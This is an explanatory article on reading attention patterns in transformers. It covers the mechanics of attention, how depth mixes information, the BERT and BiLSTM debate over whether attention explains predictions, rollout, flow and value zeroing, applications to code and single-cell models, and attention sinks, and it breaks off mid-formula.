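# Reading attention patterns in deep and one-layer transformers

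## What an attention pattern is and what stacking layers does to it

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, processes a sequence, usually text, by letting each position draw information from other positions. Attention is the operation that moves this information. It produces a table of weights, called an attention pattern or attention map, with one row per position. Each row shows how much that position draws on itself and on every other position it can access.

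People use attention patterns to study how a model works because the patterns are easy to plot and often look sensible. For example, the row for a verb may put most of its weight on the verb's subject, which suggests that the model has found the subject. The reliability of this inference depends a good deal on how many layers the model has. The patterns of a deep model are hard to interpret, so researchers either process them further or train a model with a single attention layer on the same task and study that instead.

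### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The model also encodes each token's position, either in this vector or later, in the attention calculation.

From here on every position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. A standard layer does this twice: once with its attention heads, which copy information between positions, and once with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, unroll the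 layers one by one and arrive at a plain sum:

stream after layer ℓ = embedding + all head outputs from layers 1 to ℓ + all MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer writes to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. The paper leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights.

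### One attention head, step by step

The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. A single head then does the following:

1. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q(i) = W_Q x(i), a key k(i) = W_K x(i) and a value v(i) = W_V x(i). These are short vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries.
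2. It compares the query at position i with the key at each visible position j, by taking their dot product and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The result is the score s(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d.
3. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)). These weights are row i of the attention pattern.
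4. It averages the values with those weights, r(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) v(j), multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the output W_O r(i) to the residual stream at position i.

In matrix form, the attention pattern is A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), with one query per row of Q and one key per row of K. The dot products are divided by √d because they tend to grow with d, the number of entries in each query and key. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without this division, the softmax would end up in a range where gradients nearly vanish, and training would become very slow.

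Take the three tokens "the cat sat" and a toy head with d = 4, so that √d = 2. Suppose the query at "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The row for "sat" then comes out like this:

| Position | Key | Dot product with query | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sat | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

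The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. At "sat", this head draws about two thirds of its information from "cat". In models that predict the next token, such as the GPT series, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the row for "the" would be (1, 0, 0) whatever the keys were. BERT, an earlier Google model trained to fill in blanked-out words, lets every position attend to the whole input.

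### Where a head attends and what it copies

The four matrices do two separate jobs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j) / √d, so W_Q and W_K affect the score only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. This product is the query-key part, which determines where the head attends. Position j then contributes A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j) to position i. Here the product W_O W_V, called the output-value part, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

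An attention pattern shows only what the query-key part computes. Suppose that in the example the value vector at "cat" has length 0.1 and the one at "the" has length 5. The contributions then have lengths of about 0.07 and 0.45, so the head moves far more from "the", although the map shows the largest weight on "cat". This happens in practice because a head that finds no match sometimes attends to a default token whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore scale each weight by the length of the value vector before they plot it. The scaled plot still doesn't show what information moves. They found hints that some heads attend to the current token to write its negative, which would clear information out of the stream, so a bright cell may mark a deletion. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the general point that attention indicates where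 information may flow, but not always what the information is, how the model transforms it or whether the prediction needs it.

### What depth changes

In the first layer, each position still holds only its own token. If a first-layer head at "sat" attends to "cat", it copies information about the word "cat", so the labels on the attention map are accurate.

After the first layer, the stream at "sat" contains "sat" plus whatever the heads copied there, much of it from "cat". A second-layer head that attends to "sat" reads this mixture, but the map's column is still labelled "sat". Using gradients in BERT, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a position's own token accounts for less than a third of its vector after one layer and about a tenth after twelve. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Explain't* that by the middle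 layers the vectors no longer point in nearly the same direction as the original embeddings. They also shuffled the token embeddings and added noise to the attention scores, and report that the maps still looked linguistically structured, though they describe these attention results only in words and give no figures. If a map looks just as grammatical after its input has been scrambled, its appearance is poor evidence that the model is tracking grammar.

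The original token can usually still be recovered from the last layer of BERT. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to do this, and it got 93% of the input tokens right. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the token's identity survives alongside a lot of other information, and the map doesn't show which of this information a head is using.

Mixing also affects the patterns themselves. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can build on an earlier one. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's query, key or value. If it enters the query or key, it changes where the later head attends, and if it enters the value, the later head passes on what the earlier one had already moved. Two heads linked through the value behave like one extra head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, and this pattern doesn't appear when the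 heads are plotted one at a time.

An attention map also does not show the MLPs or the residual connections. The MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and transform each position's vector nonlinearly between attention layers. The residual connections carry the stream past every layer unchanged, so information can reach the output without passing through any given head. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) shows how important this bypass is. It proves that in a network of attention layers with no residual connections or MLPs, under a condition on the size of the weights, the vectors at all positions converge on one another extremely fast as depth grows.

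The same paper gives a way to count the routes information can take from input to output. The count leaves out the MLPs, because their nonlinearity prevents a clean split into routes. In each layer, information either goes through one of H heads or takes the bypass, so there are H + 1 options per layer and (H + 1)^L routes over L layers. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one input yields 12 × 12 = 144 attention patterns, few enough for a patient person to look through, but there are 13^12 routes, or about 2.3 × 10^13. One of these routes skips every layer, 144 go through exactly one head, 9,504 go through two, and close to nine trillion go through a head in all twelve layers.

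Most of these routes may not matter much. Dong and colleagues trained six-layer models on three small tasks (memorising random labels, sorting letters, and finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set), then sampled routes of a given length and ran them on their own. Routes through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing. The models were small, with two or three heads per layer, and it's unclear how far the result applies to large language models. Still, the number of routes is best read as an upper limit on the difficulty.

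### What a single layer avoids, and what it lacks

With one attention layer, most of these problems go away. Every head reads the embeddings directly, so a column labelled "cat" stands for "cat". No head can change another head's pattern or pass on what another head copied, and twelve heads give 13 routes instead of trillions. If the model also has no MLP, each head reduces to two tables over the vocabulary. One holds an attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other shows how attending to a given token raises or lowers the odds of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 each table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many for a person to keep in mind. Adding an MLP makes the model harder to understand, but there is only one, and only the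 final readout comes after it.

A one-layer transformer cannot make one lookup depend on the result of another. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) studies about the simplest task where this matters. The input is a number i, then n bits, then an end token, at which the model must output the i-th bit. In a one-layer model, the query comes from the end token, which is always the same, and the key at each bit comes from that bit and its position. Neither contains i, so the head has to spread its attention over the bits in the same proportions whatever i is. This compresses all n bits into one vector, from which the MLP must extract the right one. The paper proves that, even with infinitely precise arithmetic, no one-layer transformer can do this if its number of parameters grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Two layers are enough, since the first can copy i to every bit's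 position. One layer is also enough if i comes last instead of first, because the query then contains i. In the experiments, one-layer transformers failed to learn the version with i first on every training run at 64 bits, the longest length tested.

Similar limits hold for other tasks that need two steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved one for the task of an induction head, which is to find the last occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions given in the input when n log n > H(d + 1)p, where n is the number of items the functions cover, H the number of heads, d the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision. Finding the birthday of someone's father is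 an example of such a composition.

These results depend on size. For a layer as wide as one of BERT's, with 12 heads and 768 dimensions, computing at 16 bits, the right-hand side is about 148,000, and n has to reach roughly 11,000 before the condition holds (taking logarithms to base 2). A task with a few dozen items is well below that, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer model learning it. But a one-layer model trained on a task is a different model from the deep one. It can show that a certain method works for the task, but no theorem settles whether the deep model uses that method.

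### How researchers test a reading

An interpretation of an attention pattern is a hypothesis. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes attention maps as a source of plausible hypotheses rather than an account of the underlying computation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it matches what the model computes. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the usual way to check whether it is faithful is to intervene on the model.

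Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with a constant such as zero or its average, to see what the model loses. Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output on a different input, such as the same sentence with another name. In both cases, Barez and colleagues define the effect as the model's score on the original run minus its score on the altered one. A known weakness of ablation is that the rest of the model may receive inputs unlike any it received during training. Dong and colleagues encountered this problem when they removed the residual connections from trained models and found that the MLPs did nothing to slow the collapse. They warned against reading much into that result because the removal had drastically changed the MLPs' inputs.

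Probing is less invasive and provides weaker evidence. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. The linear map that recovered 93% of BERT's tokens is evidence of this kind.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers often count a circuit as faithful if ablating it destroys the behaviour (necessity) and if it preserves the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced with reference values (sufficiency). Suppose a model scores 0.90 on a task, 0.18 with the circuit ablated, and 0.63 with only the circuit intact. Necessity is then 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8 and sufficiency is 0.63/0.90 = 0.7. Real circuits rarely score high on both tests while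 staying small. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, partly because models tend to have redundant pathways.

All of these scores depend on the inputs used to compute them. The training distribution is the range of inputs that training drew from. Testing inside it means using new examples of the same kind, and testing outside it means using a kind that training left out. Examples longer than any in training test length generalisation, while examples that combine familiar operations in unfamiliar ways test compositional generalisation. Two different mechanisms can give the same outputs on every input from the training distribution and different outputs on other inputs, so an explanation tested only inside the distribution may not predict what the model does outside it. Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads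 outside the distribution by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which the ordinary statistics of language don't help to predict. The heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier repetition.

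## BERT: whether attention maps explain predictions

The argument over whether attention maps explain a model's predictions dates mostly from 2019. That year, one group found heads in BERT that closely match English grammar, while another found that in an older kind of network, attention weights were a poor guide to which words had decided the prediction. The two findings are compatible, because a head can link every object to its verb without that link affecting the prediction.

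### Heads that track grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated every attention head in the base version of BERT as a classifier. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles annotated to link each word to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. The test involves no training, so a good score can't come from a classifier learning grammar during its own training, which is always a worry with probes.

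Some relations can be guessed from position alone, since the noun often comes right after "the". Clark and colleagues therefore also scored the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the next word". The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the best head on each relation.

| Relation | Best single head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Particle and verb ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
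| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The direct-object head stands out most, beating the fixed rule by almost 47 points. On noun compounds, the best head only ties with the rule, and on subjects, a textbook dependency, it reaches only 58.5%. No single head does well at grammar in general. Picking the best of 144 heads, each read in both directions, somewhat inflates the small leads.

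One head also does fairly well at coreference, which means finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing. It picks a correct mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that matches words and 69% for a more elaborate rule-based system. To measure how much grammar the maps together contain, Clark and colleagues trained a small parser on all the maps plus standard word vectors. It linked 77% of words correctly, well above the same parser using a BERT whose weights were mostly random.

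A lot of BERT's attention goes to tokens with no grammatical role. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it goes to the separator, a token that marks the end of a text segment and would get about 1/64 if attention were even. The direct-object head mostly attends to the separator when the current word isn't a noun. Clark and colleagues also computed gradients, which measure how much a small change in an attention weight would change BERT's error. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to separators were very small. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. Large language models show the same pattern, usually called an attention sink. If this explanation is right, the largest weight in a row may well have the least effect on BERT's output.

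All of these results compare attention maps with grammar. Clark and colleagues didn't remove the direct-object head to see which predictions got worse, so their results can't show whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

### The dispute over recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, directly tested the link between attention weights and predictions, though not in BERT. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and keep a running state. A single attention layer on top gives each word's state a weight, averages the states with those weights and passes the average to a small classifier. Each text has only one row of weights, which researchers often showed as a heatmap over the words to explain the classifier's decision.

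Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the heatmap is faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes after deleting the word), then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on IMDb movie reviews, about 0.4 on short sentiment sentences, and only 0.08 to 0.13 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention; their τ was higher by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

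When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement rose to 0.65 or more on all three datasets. They suspected that the BiLSTM's recurrent states had lowered it, since each state can hold information from the whole text while the heatmap labels it with one word. Transformers with several layers have the same problem. The simpler encoder and a one-layer transformer both avoid it because each vector they attend to holds information from only one word.

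Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative movie review, the model put a lot of attention on "waste". They found other weights that moved it to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01 (strongly negative). Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was a set of hospital records, where the task was to detect diabetes. The positive cases there probably depend on a few telltale words, and changing the attention on those records changed the prediction.

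Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, without using the parts of the model that normally compute them, so nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a two-class classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't refute it.

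Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the task needs attention at all. They froze the attention weights so that every word counted equally, then retrained the model. On the hockey and baseball posts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. This dataset also had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study, so part of the disagreement Jain and Wallace found comes from a task where attention hardly matters.

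Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained an adversary, a complete second model whose loss rewards it for matching the first model's outputs while moving its attention elsewhere:

loss = distance between outputs − λ · divergence between attention weights

The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the adversary's attention away from the original model's. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.906, as good as the original, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. So alternative weights exist in properly trained models, although they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace constructed.

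The last test uses attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this model too. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
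| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights help on every dataset. The adversary's weights do worse than equal weights on two of the four, so the original weights are not arbitrary. The test shows that the original weights pick out useful words, but not that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can give a plausible explanation, but that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation.

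The adversary is a different model, though, and each map could be accurate for its own model. Two models with the same outputs and different maps therefore don't show that either map is wrong. There is a proof that transformers that match brackets can have the same outputs and different maps.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so it is less clear than the two titles suggest how much of it applies to BERT. Even for these classifiers, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method could not produce different attention weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

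The results from scrambling attention weights in a BiLSTM are weak evidence about BERT. A BiLSTM's recurrent states have already moved information between words before attention is applied, so scrambling the weights may have little effect on the prediction. In BERT, attention is the only way for one position to affect another. The weak correlations are a stronger reason for caution, because BERT's vectors also mix information from different words.

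Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that, in their tests, ranking by attention combined with its gradient predicted importance better than ranking by attention alone. This is consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that the separator in BERT had large attention weights but tiny gradients.

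### Tracing attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to undo the mixing between layers using only the maps. They first average the heads in each layer into one table A. To account for the residual connection, they replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the table in which every position attends only to itself. Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies these tables across the layers:

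rollout = (0.5A_L + 0.5I) ⋯ (0.5A_2 + 0.5I)(0.5A_1 + 0.5I)

Each entry in the result is the total weight of all paths from one position in the top layer to one input token. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

In an example with two tokens and two layers, the first token attends only to itself, and the second gives the first 0.8 of its attention in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2. After the adjustment, the second token's row is (0.4, 0.6) in layer 1 and (0.05, 0.95) in layer 2. Information from the first token can reach the second by moving in layer 2, with weight 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, or by moving in layer 1 and staying there through layer 2, with weight 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. Rollout adds these weights and gives the first token 0.43, compared with 0.1 in the raw layer-2 map.

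Attention flow, the other method, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from a position in the top layer to an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the direct route can carry 0.05 and the other route 0.4, for a total of 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the second token. The two flows add up to more than 1 because the algorithm computes each one separately. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes sixteen times as much.

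Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets …", and it was right 96% of the time. On 2,000 sentences, they blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They correlated these changes with the attention of a special classification token, whose final vector the model uses to answer. As with τ, a correlation of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

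| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods are far better than raw attention. But the raw map of layer 1, where every column still stands for its own word, does about as well as either method after all six layers. Results for individual sentences vary a lot around these averages.

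The improvement from rollout and flow nearly vanished on a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients on 100 sentences, using DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge sentiment. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a spread of about 0.2 between sentences.

Rollout and flow both assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls unjustified. The result in the two-token example depends heavily on this assumption. If the residual connection's share were 0.9 instead of 0.5, rollout would give the first token 0.09, and with no residual connection it would give 0.82. Both methods also leave out the value vectors and the MLPs.

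Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in GPT-style models, where no position can attend to later ones. If there are two tokens and the second always splits its attention evenly between them, then after the adjustment it keeps 0.75 of its weight in each layer, and the rest moves permanently to the first token. Over 12 layers the second token keeps 0.75^12, or about 3%. Rollout would then attribute about 97% of an answer to the first token, which may have contributed very little.

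### Measuring what each token contributes

To allow for differences in the size of value vectors, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based weighting in 2020. It scores each pair of tokens by the length of the vector that one passes to the other:

score(i, j) = ‖A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)‖

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* recounts an earlier finding that, for frequent tokens, larger attention weights tend to go with shorter vectors, so the two partly offset each other. Scoring contributions by length ignores direction, so two long contributions that cancel each other both get high scores. The score also leaves out what the rest of the layer does with the attention heads' output.

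*Quantifying Context Mixing* introduces value zeroing, which takes in the whole layer. For a pair of positions i and j it works as follows:

1. Run the layer normally and store the output vector at position i.
2. Set the value vector of token j to zero in every head. Leave the queries and keys alone, so that the attention pattern stays the same.
3. Run the rest of the layer, including the MLP, and take the new output at i.
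4. Score the pair by the cosine distance (a measure of the difference in direction) between the two outputs.

The paper tests this on sentences where one cue word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the choice between "do" and "does" depends on "pictures". BERT gets 96% of these right, and 99% after fine-tuning, so a good score should identify the cue word as important for filling the blank. Raw attention did worse at this than random numbers. Norm-based weighting did clearly better, and value zeroing did best.

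Two further tests don't rely on human expectations. One trains a probe on each layer to predict singular or plural from the vector at the blank, and checks whether the probe does better in layers where the score for the cue word is higher. The other blanks out words, as Abnar and Zuidema did. The table shows the correlations, first for pretrained and then fine-tuned BERT.

| Score | Agreement with the probe | Agreement with blanking out |
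|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norm-based | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual connection and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

The fourth row is a 2021 extension by Kobayashi and colleagues, who concluded from it that BERT's layers mostly preserve each token's vector and mix in little from the context. *Quantifying Context Mixing* disputes this, arguing that the vector in the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers.

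The scores in the last column were all combined across layers with rollout, so the entry for raw attention is ordinary attention rollout. It does slightly worse than chance, although it reached 0.71 in the small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained. One likely reason is BERT's attention to special tokens. In one of the paper's worked examples, the attention-based scores concentrated on the classification token, which this task doesn't use, whereas the small model's answer came from that token.

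Value zeroing scores highest in each test, but 0.31 is still a weak correlation. It also relies on rollout to combine layers, so it makes the same equal-shares assumption. In the test sentences, a single word determines the answer and BERT is nearly always right, so the tests can't show whether the score would predict BERT's behaviour on sentences it gets wrong. There is also no agreed standard for judging these scores. Gradient-based scores, which Jain and Wallace as well as Abnar and Zuidema used as a reference, had correlations with the probe between −0.77 and −1.00, because they identified the cue word only in the early layers.

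Another approach, which Jain and Wallace mention as promising, is to train a model so that its attention matches the words people mark as their reasons. This should make its attention maps more convincing to readers. But the model could still base its answer on something else, so its maps need the same checks as any others.

### Larger models and other data

Recent criticism concerns transformers themselves. Abdelhalim and colleagues, for example, report that shuffled embeddings can produce attention maps that look grammatical. Clark and colleagues' comparison with fixed rules partly addresses this, since a head that merely attends to the next word wouldn't beat those rules. But the comparison doesn't show whether the prediction depends on a head that really does track grammatical objects. Testing that requires changing the head and checking whether the prediction changes.

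A large model also has too many attention maps for anyone to look through, so Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, used an image model to find patterns in them. They ran StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, on 256-token pieces of Java and treated each attention map as a picture. Their image model, AP-MAE, learned to fill in the hidden half of a map from the visible half, and in doing so learned to summarise a map as a short vector. Katzy and colleagues used these vectors to sort each head's maps into groups. Some groups showed diagonals like those of induction heads, and others showed vertical stripes, where many positions attend to one token. They also found nested squares that they had not seen in earlier work. The squares didn't appear when the input was random tokens, so they probably depend on the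 structure of real code.

The groups predict errors to some extent. For each task, Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether StarCoder2's completion was correct, using only the group that each head's map fell into. Half the completions were correct, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifiers were 55 to 60% accurate for variable names and text strings, and just over 70% accurate for line endings in the largest model.

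The researchers then switched off the heads that had the most influence on the classifier, using 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. For line endings, removing a few heads fixed up to 271 more completions than it broke, which is the 13.6% gain the paper reports (271 out of 2,000). The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because a model that is right more than half the time has fewer errors to fix.

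Removing more heads made every correct completion wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this collapse took 100 to 400 removals, depending on the task and the order of removal. Removing heads at random caused only a gradual decline. The collapse also happened when the removed heads had patterns that predicted a wrong answer, so a pattern that accompanies errors doesn't mean the model would do better without that head. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete inside the model, but they haven't tested this. They present AP-MAE as a way to find heads worth studying, and say it doesn't explain what those heads do.

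Biologists also read attention maps in Geneformer, a BERT-style model that takes a cell as input, with genes as tokens. Researchers often take a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this against experiments that turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed.

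The measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a gene that changed above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention scored 0.704, and plain correlation between the two genes' activity scored 0.703. How much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell scored 0.881, even though this number involves no model and ignores which gene the experiment turned down. Combining three simple properties of this kind gave 0.895, and adding attention to them changed the result by −0.0004 over 559,720 pairs of genes.

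For these experiments, attention adds nothing to much simpler predictors, although it does contain some real biology. In the preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), Kendiukhov also compared the attention maps with a database of known regulatory links. The best layer scored 0.750, against 0.649 for correlation. A real link can still be useless for predicting an experiment, for example because the cell compensates for the change. The published version adds a check on artificial data with known links, which the method detected.

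The preprint also reports ablations. Removing the 50 heads that best matched the database did not significantly change the score (0.701, against a baseline of 0.704), while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that the apparently regulatory heads play no causal role. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the ablations may have been unable to affect the score. The baseline comes from the attention in layer 13, and the heads that best match the database tend to be in late layers. If the ablation scores also come from layer 13, removing heads in later layers could not have changed them. That would also explain why removing all of layer 14 gave exactly the baseline score.

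Kendiukhov's main test concerns what biologists can learn about cells from attention, not whether attention explains the model's output. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) seek to explain model outputs without using attention. One of their objections to attention is that a map is the same whichever output one asks about, so it can't show why the model chose one cell type over another. They instead start from the chosen output and work backwards through the whole network, splitting the output's score among the input genes.

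Genes that biologists use to recognise a cell type appeared near the top of this ranking far more often than in a ranking by activity. For subtypes of blood cells, the match was closer when the model's answer was correct than when it was wrong. In the models that receive genes in order of activity, the scores are also concentrated at the start of the list. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether those genes matter because of their biology or because of their position.

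## Attention sinks: why so much attention goes to the first token

In many heads of a large language model, most positions give most of their attention to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. On an attention map, this appears as a bright first column with the rest nearly dark. BERT's heads attend to the separator token in a similar way. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, also lists sinks at delimiters and at background patches in image models.

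There are two common ways to measure a sink. The first is the average share of attention that goes to the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports this for the smallest GPT-2, and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a model with 15 billion parameters. The second is the proportion of heads in which that share exceeds a threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 80% for Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

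| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers 4–11 | Share of attention on the first token | 56.3% |
| 15-billion-parameter model, all layers | Share of attention on the first token | 46.7% |
| The same model, layer 21 | Share of attention on the first token | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Heads above the 80% threshold | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Heads above the 80% threshold | 73.5% |
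| Llama 3.1 405B | Heads above the 80% threshold | 78.3% |

Every position can attend to the first token, but this advantage explains very little of the effect. Ran-Milo and colleagues used texts of 40 tokens and counted only the attention from the second half. If those positions spread their attention evenly, the first token would get about 3.4%, but it got 56.3%, more than sixteen times as much.

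### How a head can do nothing

The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights in each row add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, even when no earlier token is relevant. It can get nearly the same result by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to some other word, and their value vectors have lengths 0.063 and 7.872, which Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured in a small model in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.063 = 0.057, and the other word contributes one of length 0.1 × 7.872 = 0.787, almost fourteen times as long. Even if the 0.1 were split evenly among ten words with value vectors of that length at right angles to one another, their combined contribution would have length 0.25, still over four times that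 of the first token. The first token's column is bright in a map of attention weights, but it would be dark under norm-based weighting, which multiplies each weight by the length of its value vector.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, turn this into a formula. Let a be the weight on the sink, and treat the sink's value as exactly zero. The weighted average of the values is then

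r = (1 − a) · Σⱼ b(j) v(j)

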